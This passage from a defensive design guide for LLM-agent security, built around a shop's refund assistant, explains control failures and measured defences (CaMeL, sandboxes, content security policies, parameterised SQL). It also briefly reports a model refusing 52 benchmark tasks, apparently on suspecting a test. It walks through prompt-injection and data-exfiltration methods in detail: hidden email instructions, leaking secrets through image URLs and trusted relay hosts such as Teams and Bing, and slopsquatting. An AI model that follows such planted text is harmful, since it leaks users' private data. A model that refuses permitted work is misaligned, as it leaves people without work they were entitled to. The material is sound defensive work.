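Shaw also deliberately made the interception points lose a call's arguments. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, because the current policy didn't depend on what was missing. Only a comparison with the original call revealed the loss. A log should therefore keep both the call the agent proposed and the version the policy service received.

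The decision times come from one laptop, but even the slowest is much shorter than a model call that takes several seconds, so speed is a poor reason to choose the wrapper. As the Red Hat experiment showed, someone who controls the client can bypass a check inside it, and a coding agent may be able to edit the code that contains the check.

### When the check itself fails

If the policy service is down, a fail-closed system refuses the call, and a fail-open system lets it through. By default, Oathpost failed open and raised an alert, even for agents whose policy was supposed to be enforced.

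This setting determined how serious the hook's defect was. When set to fail closed, the hook refused the call, gave the wrong reason and left no record of a decision. When set to fail open, it returned no answer and added one to a counter of missing decisions, and the coding agent's own permission settings then determined whether the call ran. Shaw tested the hook alone, without a real coding agent.

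Teams choose fail-open so that a ten-minute outage doesn't stop their product, which makes sense if outages are accidents. But an attacker who can flood the policy service, or find an input it can't read, can turn off a fail-open check. If the check fails closed, the same attacker can only delay refunds.

The record should set the behaviour for each tool, because a supplier's default may be wrong for some of them:

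| Tool | If no decision arrives within two seconds | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Search the published returns policy | Fail open and log the call | The usual answer |
| Look up an order | Fail closed | A link to their account page |
| Issue a refund | Fail closed and alert the payments team | A form that goes to staff |
| Save a case summary | Fail closed | The usual answer, with no summary saved |

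"No decision" should cover outages, timeouts, errors, answers the software can't read and calls the interception point can't translate. The record should also name the person who monitors the number of missing decisions.

Many systems have an observe mode, which logs what the policy would have decided but never blocks anything. It is a good way to try out a new rule, but the design record needs an end date for the trial. Otherwise a team may believe for months that the rule is protecting it when it is only logging.

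A refusal can still leave the agent with something useful to do. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which the service that runs the calls fails closed and replies with one of a few fixed messages. The message might suggest saving a draft and asking the user to approve it. Because its wording is fixed, the message can't reveal protected data.

### Where an argument came from

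Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send Bob a summary of the supply contract. While searching her mailbox, the assistant reads an email from Dana, who works for a rival supplier. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to Dana. Bob and Dana are both supplier contacts on file, so the allow-list accepts either. A check that examines only the finished call can't distinguish a recipient named by Alice from one named in Dana's email.

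Blocking every call that outside text has influenced would stop the attack, but also ordinary work. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of a web page emailed to their boss. The page is supposed to determine the body of the email, but it must not determine the recipient.

A cruder method marks the whole session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted text, and then requires a person to approve more of the agent's actions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares this method with other defences. The method would be useless for the support assistant, because every session begins with a stranger's message.

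The refund tool does not need this information, because its rules already check each argument against the shop's records. Tracking the source is more valuable for an assistant like Alice's, which has many legitimate recipients and no record of which one she meant.

### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the choice of actions apart from the reading of untrusted text. It uses two models, following an earlier idea of Simon Willison's. The first sees Alice's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the data. It writes a short program:

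```
contract = find_document("supply contract with Bob")
summary = summarise(contract)
send_mail(to="Bob", body=summary)
```

Ordinary software runs the program line by line. For the second line, it calls the other model, which reads the contract but has no tools. If the search returns Dana's email by mistake, the instruction in it can spoil the summary, but it can't add a payment or change the recipient.

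The software also attaches two labels to every value, one recording its sources and the other recording who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The summary inherits both labels from the contract. Before the email goes out, a policy can check that the recipient's address came from Alice and that Bob is allowed to read the contract.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection breaks down when agents give each other work. In their example, every agent runs CaMeL. A coordinating agent gets information about job applicants from a database agent and passes a summary to a third agent, which is supposed to send it to a colleague. The third agent treats the coordinator's whole message as its user's request, including an instruction that someone planted in the database, so it writes a program that also emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

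Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, which may not contain anything that came from a tool. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. They tested it on 949 attacks per model and 97 ordinary tasks, spread over several cooperating agents:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
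|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable refused 52 tasks, perhaps because it detected a security test, and its task figures exclude them. With those tasks included, it completed 69.1% of tasks without CaMeL and 52.6% with multi-CaMeL.

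Most of the lost tasks failed because the first model has to finish its plan before it sees any data. If an email turns out to require an extra step, a CaMeL agent can take that step only if the program already allows for it. Stronger models write programs that cover more cases, so they lose fewer tasks. Even so, on a second set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent cut Fable's completion rate from 88.4% to 67.0%.

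The GPT-5.5 row may understate the value of an outside control, because the test used fixed attacks. In that row, the control lowered task completion by 21 points, and every attack had already failed without it. But in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every model. A fairer test of an outside control assumes that the attacker has already manipulated the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result doesn't depend on how susceptible the model is to attack.

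Peters-Gill and colleagues, including Ilia Shumailov, who helped create CaMeL, ran it without any policies on the labels, so their figures measure only the separation of planning from reading. They acknowledge that CaMeL's software can miss an indirect influence. Suppose Alice's program sends the order to Dana if a report mentions a shortage and to Bob if it doesn't. The report then determines who gets the order, but the recipient's name may keep its "trusted" label because it was written into the program.

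Checking the labels can reduce the number of tasks a system completes. In *SPA* (2026), another system that plans before it reads, planning alone let four of 949 attacks succeed and completed 53.0% of tasks. Adding checks on where data could flow stopped those four attacks but cut completed tasks to 29.0%, typically because the checks wouldn't let text from one tool become an argument for a more trusted tool. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how to finish a task after such a refusal as a separate research topic.

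Fan and colleagues try to recover some of this work by giving each argument a role. A "target", such as a recipient or file path, must come from a trusted source, while "content", such as the body of an email, can come from anywhere. On the three strongest of the five models they tested, their system stopped all the attacks and completed 38% to 46% of tasks. On the same models, CaMeL completed 29% to 31%, and having no defence allowed 46% to 60%.

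They say that CaMeL has to evaluate a call as a whole, which seems unfair to a design that labels every value separately. Their comparison used their own version of CaMeL, and the original might perform better with well-written policies. Their system also has to infer where some values came from, and in a check on 20 real tools it was right 77.4% of the time. This is hard when a model paraphrases text, a problem that *AGATE* (2026) also reports.

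Ma and Schmid avoid some of the guessing by keeping protected data away from the model. When their agent reads an invoice, it receives a reference number and a short summary with details such as the supplier, amount and due date. The agent can ask to send the invoice to a named person. A separate service checks the request, replaces the reference with the real document and sends it. With an older model, GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate fell from 31.48% to 0.64%, and the task completion rate fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. The summary still reveals some information, so a team has to decide which fields it may contain.

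### Sandboxes and network limits

An outside check can stop only the calls that reach it. *guardscope* (2026) identifies 15 paths through which an agent can act, including tool calls. An agent that can run commands could write a script that contacts the payment provider directly, bypassing a gateway in front of the refund tool. To find such gaps, *guardscope* runs a fixed set of actions and compares the check's log with activity recorded at the operating system's kernel. It then classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented.

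A sandbox closes many of these other paths. It is an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, in which the operating system limits the files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. The PocketOS agent needed both a token from an unrelated file and a connection to the cloud provider. A sandbox that held only the files for its task would have kept the agent from reading the token, and a network rule could have blocked the connection. Backups under a separate account would have survived even if both limits had failed.

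For the refund assistant, the arrangement could be:

- The assistant's software can connect to the model provider and the policy service, and to nothing else.
- The payment key is stored with the service that runs approved calls, on a different machine.
- The payment provider accepts requests only from that machine.

Ma and Schmid's design assumes this kind of separation, because requiring approval provides little protection if the agent can reach the payment provider without it.

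Network rules should name the permitted addresses and block the rest, for the same reason that an action allow-list names the permitted actions. But data can still leave through a permitted address, as in Willison's GitHub example. A web proxy can look for secrets in outgoing traffic, but it has to decrypt the traffic first.

A sandbox also can't apply the shop's business rules. A £39 refund and a £3,900 refund go to the same address in the same format, so the limit on the amount has to stay in the policy. The sandbox ensures that the request reaches the policy. A team can check this by trying to contact the payment provider directly from inside the sandbox with a valid key, which should fail.

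## Handling output that people see

A sandbox can keep the support assistant's software from contacting unapproved servers, but it doesn't cover the customer's browser. If an answer includes an image, the browser fetches it from whatever server the answer names. Chi points out in *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags* that rendering the image is enough to send data out. A model that has followed instructions planted in a ticket can therefore send private data to an attacker without making a tool call, so the policy service has nothing to check.

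### From model text to a web page

Most chat products have the model write Markdown, a simple notation in which asterisks make text bold and brackets mark a link. An answer then typically goes through five steps:

1. The model's text arrives in small pieces.
2. A Markdown parser turns the text into HTML, the language of web pages.
3. Other code may change the HTML, for instance to turn order numbers into links.
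4. A sanitiser removes any HTML that the product doesn't permit.
5. The browser builds the page and requests every image in it.

Step 5 requires no click. This is harmless when the shop's developers chose the images, but here a model chooses them, and it may have processed a stranger's text.

A web address can carry data to whoever runs the server it names. Besides the server's name, it usually contains a path to a file and sometimes a query, which is the part after a question mark. The server's operator receives all of this and decides what it means. If the model puts Ana's postcode at the end of an image address, the attacker's server records the postcode, even if there is no image to send back. Microsoft (2025) notes that the data can go in the path, the query or a subdomain, which is part of the server's name.

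This is one of the older attacks on chat assistants. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and has seen dozens of cases since. He writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that Microsoft protected Bing Chat in May 2023. OpenAI added a first check that December but left it out of its macOS and iOS apps. A design record should therefore list every screen that shows an answer. For the refund assistant, that includes the staff's ticket system, where the case summaries appear.

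### Rules for each step

| Step | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the Markdown | Turn off raw HTML, so that any tags the model writes appear as text | Markdown normally lets a writer insert HTML |
| Sanitise | Do this after the last change to the HTML, and keep only listed elements and attributes | A later change can create an image or link that the sanitiser never saw |
| Load images | Accept only listed hosts, or use the shop's own proxy | The browser loads images without a click |
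| Show links | Display the destination's domain next to the link | The words of a link can name one site while its address leads to another |
| Send the page | Set a content security policy | The browser can block what the earlier steps missed |
| Stream the answer | Apply the first four rules before displaying each new piece | The browser acts on unfinished answers |

An image proxy is a server that fetches images on the customer's behalf. It hides the customer's IP address, but it still sends the image's URL to the stranger's server, including any data hidden in that URL. Removing the query string blocks the easiest way to hide data, but the path and the server's name can still carry it. A safer proxy fetches only complete URLs that the shop approved before the conversation began.

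OpenAI applies a similar idea to the whole web. According to Rehberger, its crawler keeps an index of the addresses it has found, and ChatGPT will open those without further checks. An address the model has just made up fails this check because it isn't in the index. When information from the conversation would go to a third party, OpenAI either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

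An address that existed before the conversation can't contain a secret from it, but the choice of address can still reveal one. If an attacker has *n* indexed addresses and the model opens *r* of them in a known order, the attacker learns up to

r × log₂ n bits

With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request carries about 5.2 bits, and a six-character code takes six requests. With 1,000 addresses, a six-digit code takes only two. Browsers make this harder because they may send requests out of order and reuse an image they have already loaded. Rehberger also suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. That would slow the attacker, though a larger set of addresses would partly offset this.

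The shop can avoid most of this because its assistant doesn't need images from the open web. The model can write a product number, and the shop's code can look up the photo in the catalogue. Links to help pages can work the same way.

### What a content security policy blocks

A content security policy (CSP) is a set of rules that the shop's server sends with a web page. The browser enforces them, so they still apply if the sanitiser has a bug. Each rule, or directive, covers one kind of request:

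| Directive | What it restricts | Setting for the assistant's page |
|---|---|---|
| `default-src` | Most content without a rule of its own, such as video | Nothing allowed |
| `img-src` | Images | The shop's image server |
| `script-src` | Programs that run in the page, including any written directly into the HTML | The shop's own script files |
| `style-src` | Style sheets, which can themselves request images and fonts | The shop's own style files |
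| `connect-src` | Requests that scripts make in the background | The assistant's own server |
| `frame-src` | Other pages embedded in this one | Nothing allowed |
| `form-action` | Where a form may send what someone types | The shop's own site |
| `base-uri` | Changes to the starting point for shortened addresses | Nothing allowed |

The last two need their own settings because `default-src` doesn't cover them.

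These directives don't stop a reader from following an ordinary link, which can carry the same data as an image. A phone app applies the policy only if it displays answers in a built-in browser.

The policy covers the whole page, and a shop's pages often contain payment forms and visitor statistics from other companies, which must all be on the list. Putting the assistant in its own embedded page keeps its list short. The browser can also notify the shop when it blocks a request. A blocked image on the assistant's page should trigger an alert, since it probably means that an injection got past all the other defences.

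### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw that Aim Labs reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. The attacker only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow its instructions and put the most sensitive material in its context into an image URL. To make retrieval more likely, Aim Labs wrote one long email with sections on many subjects, each repeating the instructions.

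| Control | What it should have done | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Stop emails that contain instructions for the model | The email addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link redaction | Remove outside links from answers | The filter recognised the usual notation for a link, but not one that puts the address on a separate line |
| The need to click | Give the employee a chance to notice the link | The model wrote an image in the same overlooked notation, and the browser tried to load it automatically |
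| CSP | Stop images from unlisted servers | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched the attacker's address itself |
| Source references | Show which email influenced the answer | The email told its reader never to refer to it |

The fourth control, the CSP, failed because the browser can't check requests that an allowed server makes on its own. The browser only blocks the request if the allowed server redirects it to an unlisted one. Aim Labs first found a service that makes its own requests in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site, while the Teams service required no action from the employee.

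Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack. Aim Labs believes no administrator's setting could have prevented it, so a company using Copilot had to rely on Microsoft for protection.

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, such as classifiers, which reduce the chance of an attack, and deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails. It rightly prefers deterministic defences, but their guarantees cover only the cases their designers thought of. The link filter and the CSP were both deterministic, and EchoLeak got past them every time because their rules had gaps. The link filter would have been much harder to evade if it had examined the finished HTML, where both notations become the same kind of link.

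Reddy and Gujral think strictly separating outside text from internal documents in the prompt could have blocked the attack. They suggest, among other things, marking outside text with tags. Like Spotlighting, this would probably stop only some attempts. They also describe a Microsoft change that strips images and separate-line links from incoming outside content. This helps against images an attacker has already written, but a model can still write a new one from instructions in ordinary words. Blocking outside images when output is displayed works in both cases.

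### SearchLeak and the danger of streaming

A year later, another attack on Copilot used some of the same weaknesses. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to Microsoft's own search page with instructions in the part of the address meant for search terms. One click made Copilot follow the instructions, search the victim's mailbox and put an email's title into an image address. In the demonstration, the title contained a security code.

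Microsoft had a safeguard that made the browser display HTML tags as plain text, but applied it only when the answer was complete. While the answer was still streaming, the browser briefly treated the tags as real HTML and requested the image. The content security policy (CSP) allowed images from bing.com, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address to analyse the picture. That address, which contained the secret, was in the query string of the browser's request to Bing, so dropping the query string from image addresses would have removed the secret.

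Aim Labs had published Copilot's list of allowed image hosts in 2025, and bing.com was already on it. Microsoft had written in July 2025 that it also looks for variants when someone reports a leak. Either it missed this one or it didn't think of Bing as a relay.

The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical. Microsoft had patched it by the time Varonis published the details on 15 June. Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. Varonis also advises users to inspect links before clicking, which is weak advice when the link leads to a real Microsoft site.

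To stream safely, the shop's code should keep all the text received so far, parse and sanitise it again whenever a piece arrives, and display only the result. It should hold back each link until the address is complete, because a filter that checks each piece separately can miss an address split between two of them. The sanitiser must also work on a copy that can't load anything, because browsers may request an image as soon as a script turns HTML into page elements, even if those elements are never displayed.

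Holding back a link delays it only briefly, but a check on the meaning of a whole answer, such as a second model looking for false promises, needs the complete text. The shop might skip that check and stream the answer for general questions about blenders, while a customer awaiting a refund decision can wait a few seconds for the complete text.

### Trusted hosts that help the attacker

The same mistake appears in products from several companies. Willison describes a flaw reported in January 2026 in Superhuman, an email application. A prompt injection in one email made the application's assistant send material from dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's CSP allowed images from docs.google.com, and forms on that domain save data passed in a URL. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and fixed the flaw.

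Google Colab, a tool for writing and running code, had a similar gap in its rule for links. It showed a confirmation page before taking a user to another site, but Embrace The Red found that Colab skipped this page for links to Google's own domains. Anyone can publish a small program on one of those domains and use it to collect data.

| Product | Trusted host | What it did for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
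| Copilot (EchoLeak) | Microsoft Teams | Fetched an address supplied in the request |
| Copilot (SearchLeak) | Bing | Fetched an address supplied for an image search |
| Superhuman | Google Docs | Saved the stolen text in the attacker's form |
| Colab | Google's own domains | Let the link skip the confirmation page |

In each case, the developers seem to have trusted a host because of who owned it, when they should have asked what a stranger could make it do. Varonis recommends reviewing any allowed domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. That review would have caught Teams and Bing but not Google Forms, which fetches nothing. Developers should also leave a host off the list if outsiders can read what people send to it. Wildcards are especially risky because they allow every subdomain at once. The list Aim Labs published allowed all of sharepoint.com, where an attacker can also have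 a site.

Even a careful review of a host goes out of date when its owner adds a feature. The shop's own image server is the easiest host to keep safe, as long as nobody later adds a function that fetches pictures from other sites.

### Links that need a click

Even if an application blocks external images, links can still leak data. Google says that its Gemini assistant refuses to display external images and checks links using Safe Browsing, its service for detecting dangerous sites. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* points out that an attacker can register a new domain that Safe Browsing doesn't know yet, and if the user clicks a link to it, the data goes to the attacker. Checkmarx reported this in October 2025, and Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)".

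Checkmarx also got Microsoft's Copilot Chat to leak an access key through an image. The image never appeared on screen, but the request for it still went out. Microsoft declined to call this a vulnerability because the attack needed several non-default actions by the user, didn't work reliably in every environment and came with warnings.

These replies make some sense, because nobody can prevent every harmful click without removing links, and a search assistant would be much less useful without them. But the shop's assistant has little reason to link to strangers' sites. It can link to the shop's own pages and show any other address as plain text, without the query. A customer could still copy such an address, so the shop's code should remove any that didn't come from an approved source.

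The assumption that "the user has to click" may also stop being true when an answer leaves the chat window. PromptArmor warns that Slack and Telegram can automatically fetch a link to preview it. An agent that sends its answers through such an app can leak data as soon as the message arrives. A team that adds a messaging channel should turn off previews for the assistant's messages and list the channel as a separate sink.

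### ChatGPhish and misleading text

A stranger's text can also do harm without exposing private data. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, describes an attack on people who ask ChatGPT to summarise a web page from their browser. When the researchers added an instruction to an ordinary page, ChatGPT summarised the page, then added a fake security alert about a new device joining the user's account, with a link to the attacker's site.

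In a second version, the alert contained a QR code. This is more dangerous than a link in one respect, because the victim opens the address on a phone, where the computer's warnings and password manager can't protect them. The image also let the attacker's server record when ChatGPT displayed the answer, along with the user's network address and browser type. Permiso didn't show that private documents could leak this way.

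Permiso submitted its first report on 29 April, but OpenAI couldn't reproduce the issue. Permiso sent a more detailed version on 1 May, which the disclosure programme first classed as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso's timeline records no fix.

The attack doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's claims about its address check, which looks for addresses that might carry something from the conversation. A QR code at a fixed address carries nothing out, so a control against data theft can work perfectly and still let a phishing message through. The shop's rules on images and links would stop both versions of Permiso's attack, but not a written request for the customer to phone a number and read out their card details.

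Hidden text can also mislead people without containing an instruction. The Guardian's *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show* reports that hidden content could make ChatGPT assess a product favourably even when the same page carried negative reviews. A supplier could try this with a blender manual. A CSP would not prevent it, because the harm comes from the answer's wording.

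Fixed parts of the page can make impersonation harder. Real account alerts should appear outside the chat, in an area that the model can't write to. The shop can also display a permanent notice beside the chat that the assistant never asks for passwords or card numbers. For important facts, such as the returns period, the shop's code can show the exact sentence from the staff-approved policy directly below the model's answer. If the model has written "five years", the customer will also see the correct period, "30 days".

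Permiso attributes part of the problem to the lack of any sign that the alert came from the web page, so source labels are an obvious remedy. Ordinary software has to add them, rather than the model, because EchoLeak's email could include an instruction not to mention its source. But software can usually identify only which passages were in the context, not which one produced a given sentence. It can therefore reliably label an answer "This answer used a supplier's manual", but labels on individual sentences would often be guesses.

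It is uncertain whether readers would notice the labels. Permiso, Varonis and Aim Labs tested products and didn't measure how people respond to labels. The closest evidence is the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which people approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed more information. Those volunteers knew their task was to judge each request. A customer who only wants to know how to return a blender will probably pay less attention, and might even take a named source as a reason to believe a false answer. Labels take little work to add, so they are worth including, but the record shouldn't list them as the only control against any threat.

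## Handling output that other software runs or stores

The design record needs a stricter rule for model output that goes to a database or shell than for answers a customer reads, because a customer may hesitate at a strange answer, while a database or shell runs the query or command it receives. The rule is to treat the model's output as input from an unknown user and to make it safe for the specific system that receives it.

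The user counts as unknown even when Ana has logged in, because a stranger's ticket may have shaped the answer to her question. The right treatment depends on where the output goes (the sink), because a semicolon that is only punctuation in an email can end one command and start the next in a shell.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) traces eight well-known web weaknesses through applications that contain a model. It concludes that the weakness is usually in a component that accepts input without checking it, and that the model carries the attacker's text there. Most of the controls are therefore old ones.

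| Sink | What can go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | The query reads or changes other customers' data | A fixed query with parameters, on an account with few permissions |
| Shell | Extra characters start a second command | Run one named program directly, with its arguments as a list |
| Template (a page or email with gaps for software to fill) | The template software runs part of the text as code | Keep the template fixed and insert the output only as a value |
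| File path | `../` leads out of the intended folder | Let the shop's code choose the name, and check the final path |
| Web request | The shop's server opens an internal address that outsiders can't reach | Build the address from a checked identifier, and block internal addresses |
| XML parser | A declaration in the document makes the parser read a local file | Turn off document type definitions and external entities |
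| Terminal | Control characters hide or rewrite text on the screen | Remove them or print them as visible codes |
| Package installer | It installs an attacker's package | A list of reviewed packages and versions |
| Another model | The second model follows instructions in the output | Pass on fixed fields, and limit the second model's tools |
| Stored record | An injection returns in a later context | An origin label and an expiry date |

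The shell row has a documented case in aws-mcp-server, an MCP server that let models run Amazon's command-line program. The security company Snyk found that the input `aws -h;whoami` also ran the separate command `whoami`. An attacker could exploit this without access to the server by hiding an instruction to add the extra command in a file that a developer then showed to a coding assistant. Passing arguments as a list stops the semicolon from starting a second command. A value that begins with a dash may still act as an option, so the code has to check for that too.

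Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested the web-request row on a concert-ticket assistant whose only tool fetched any address the model gave it. The assistant's server also had administration pages that only programs on that machine could open. Direct attacks through the chat worked at least once on five of the seven models, including all 40 attempts on Llama 3.3 70B. None worked on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6.

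Adding a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt stopped all the direct attacks. But a planted concert review saying the list now included an administration page worked on Llama in all ten attempts, up from six without the list. The ten attempts shared one conversation, so they weren't independent. The researchers recommend that the application build the address itself from a checked event number. They didn't test this, but it would prevent the review from changing the address.

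Terminals are easy to forget because customers never see them. When an engineer prints a log in a terminal, any ANSI escape sequences in the text are sent to the terminal too. These sequences begin with an invisible character and can change colours, move the cursor or clear a line. A planted ticket could use them to cover the record of a bad refund with a harmless sentence. Invicti notes that OWASP's entry on output handling also covers code editors that obey these sequences. In logs, it is better to print the sequences as visible codes than to delete them, because they are evidence of an attack.

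### A question turned into a database query

Suppose Ana, who is customer 204, asks the support assistant which of her orders are late. The answer is in the shop's database, which accepts queries in a language called SQL. The most flexible design gives the model a description of the tables and runs whatever SQL it writes:

```sql
SELECT order_no, due_date FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 204 AND status = 'late';
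```

This query is correct, but it is limited to Ana's orders only because the model wrote that condition. After reading a planted ticket, the model might write `SELECT name, address FROM customers` instead. If the database account can also make changes, the model could delete the table. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) reports that instructions in the prompt may not prevent destructive queries and proposes limiting the queries themselves.

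A fixed query with parameters does this most strictly. A developer writes the SQL once and leaves gaps for the values:

```sql
SELECT order_no, due_date FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = $1 AND status = $2;
```

The shop's code fills the first gap from Ana's login, and the model chooses only the status. The database has already settled the structure of the query, so it treats a status of `late'; DROP TABLE orders` as text that matches no order. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) suggested something similar: software extracts useful strings from a question and sends them to the database only as data. Parameters give little protection if the model also writes the query around them.

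A fixed query can still leak data if one of its parameters comes from a source that shouldn't be trusted. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a chatbot that took an order number from the customer's message and looked it up without checking whose order it was. The numbers consisted of "ABC" and six digits, so they were easy to guess, and the chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details. Every query that the shop's assistant can use therefore needs to limit its results to the customer identified by the login.

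The third design lets the model write SQL but restricts the account that runs it. A read-only account prevents changes, but the model can still read everybody's orders if the account's permissions cover the whole table. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* proposes rewriting each query so that it reads only the user's own rows. PostgreSQL can do much the same with row-level permissions, which add a condition to every query on a table.

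In PostgreSQL, the account that owns a table bypasses row-level permissions by default, so the assistant needs a different account. Many applications also use a session setting to identify the current customer, and a model-written query can defeat the permissions by calling a function that changes this setting. The shop's code should parse each query and reject everything except a single `SELECT` that uses only approved tables and functions.

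| Design | Questions it can answer | What a successful injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form SQL on an ordinary account | Anything in the database | Read, change or delete whatever the account can |
| Fixed query with parameters | Those the team prepared for | Choose the wrong status, so that Ana gets a wrong answer |
| Free-form SQL on a read-only account with row-level permissions | Anything about Ana's own rows | Read internal notes in those rows, run a very slow query, or give a wrong answer |

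All three designs return stored text to the model, and that text may contain instructions. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) warns of this risk. In one published attack, the attacker planted a database record saying that there were no job postings, and the chatbot gave that answer to people who asked about jobs.

Fixed queries suit the support assistant because most customers ask the same few questions. Free-form SQL makes more sense for staff who analyse sales, provided it runs on a restricted account with a time limit for each query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* also recommends letting users review and override generated SQL in critical applications, but that helps only users who can read SQL.

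### What a schema guarantees

When another program uses the model's output, developers usually define a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of each. Ordinary code can check the finished answer and reject it if it doesn't match. Some systems enforce the schema while the model is writing, which is called constrained decoding. Before each token, the software blocks any tokens that couldn't lead to a valid answer.

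The refund assistant might produce this:

```json
{"order_no": "4471", "amount": 5000, "reason": "damaged"}
```

The schema requires a whole number for the amount, so 5,000 passes. But Ana's blender cost £39, and the refund is £50 if the payment service counts in pence or £5,000 if it counts in pounds.

The shop's code has to check the meaning against its own records:

| Field | A valid value that is still wrong | Business check |
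|---|---|---|
| Order number | Another customer's order | The order belongs to the customer who logged in |
| Amount | 5,000 pence for a blender that cost 3,900 | At most the price paid, minus earlier refunds |
| Currency and unit | 3,900 pounds instead of pence | The code takes both from the payment record |
| Reason | "Damaged" for an order still in the warehouse | The reason fits the order's status |
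| Delivery date | A date that makes a late return look timely | The code uses the courier's date and applies the returns period |
| Note | An instruction for the next model | The code stores it as outside content |
| The whole request | A second copy of a refund that already went through | The payment service recognises the repeated request |

The refund tool's allow-list already covers some of these checks, but output that goes straight into a record needs them too.

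A schema can also cause errors. If it requires a delivery date and Ana never gave one, the model has to produce a date anyway. The schema should accept "unknown", and the shop's code can then look up the date or ask her.

### Invented packages

Suppose the shop adds a feature that draws sales charts for its staff. The model writes a Python script, and the shop's software installs the packages (ready-made code) that the script needs, then runs the script. Most Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither reviews first uploads.

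Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!*, a USENIX Security conference paper by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), examined 576,000 code samples written by 16 models. Invented names made up 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open ones. The researchers then ran 500 of the prompts that had produced invented names ten more times each, and 43% of those names came back every time.

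An attacker can exploit this repetition, in an attack known as slopsquatting:

1. The attacker asks models thousands of programming questions and collects the package names that aren't in the registry.
2. The attacker registers one of those names and uploads malicious code under it.
3. A model later suggests the name to somebody else.
4. That person's software installs the package and runs the code.

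Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, estimates that collecting invented package names costs about $1,160. He gave the earlier study's prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. Those rates are close to the earlier average for commercial models, and DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model, now does about as well as the others. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one malicious package could reach users of several providers.

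These rates come from models without tools, and an agent that can search the registry should make fewer such mistakes. The rates also depend on how they are measured. Churilov's earlier rates were about a quarter higher, mostly because he had counted correct import statements as mistakes when the module name differed from the package name.

Within about six months, people registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. The exposure had no detectable effect, but the comparison could have detected only a large one. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

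Checking that a package exists before installing it does not stop slopsquatting, because the attacker has uploaded a package under the name the model invented. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the names invented by small local models were already on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes.

Other controls are meant to stop the model from producing hallucinated package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these controls on eight small models. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied constrained decoding to installation commands, so the model could produce only package names on a given list.

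| Control | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add real package names to the prompt | Djire and colleagues | The average rate fell from 29.7% to 18.1%, but for JavaScript it rose on seven of the eight models |
| Have the model check and correct its own answer | Djire and colleagues | The average rate fell to 25.6% |
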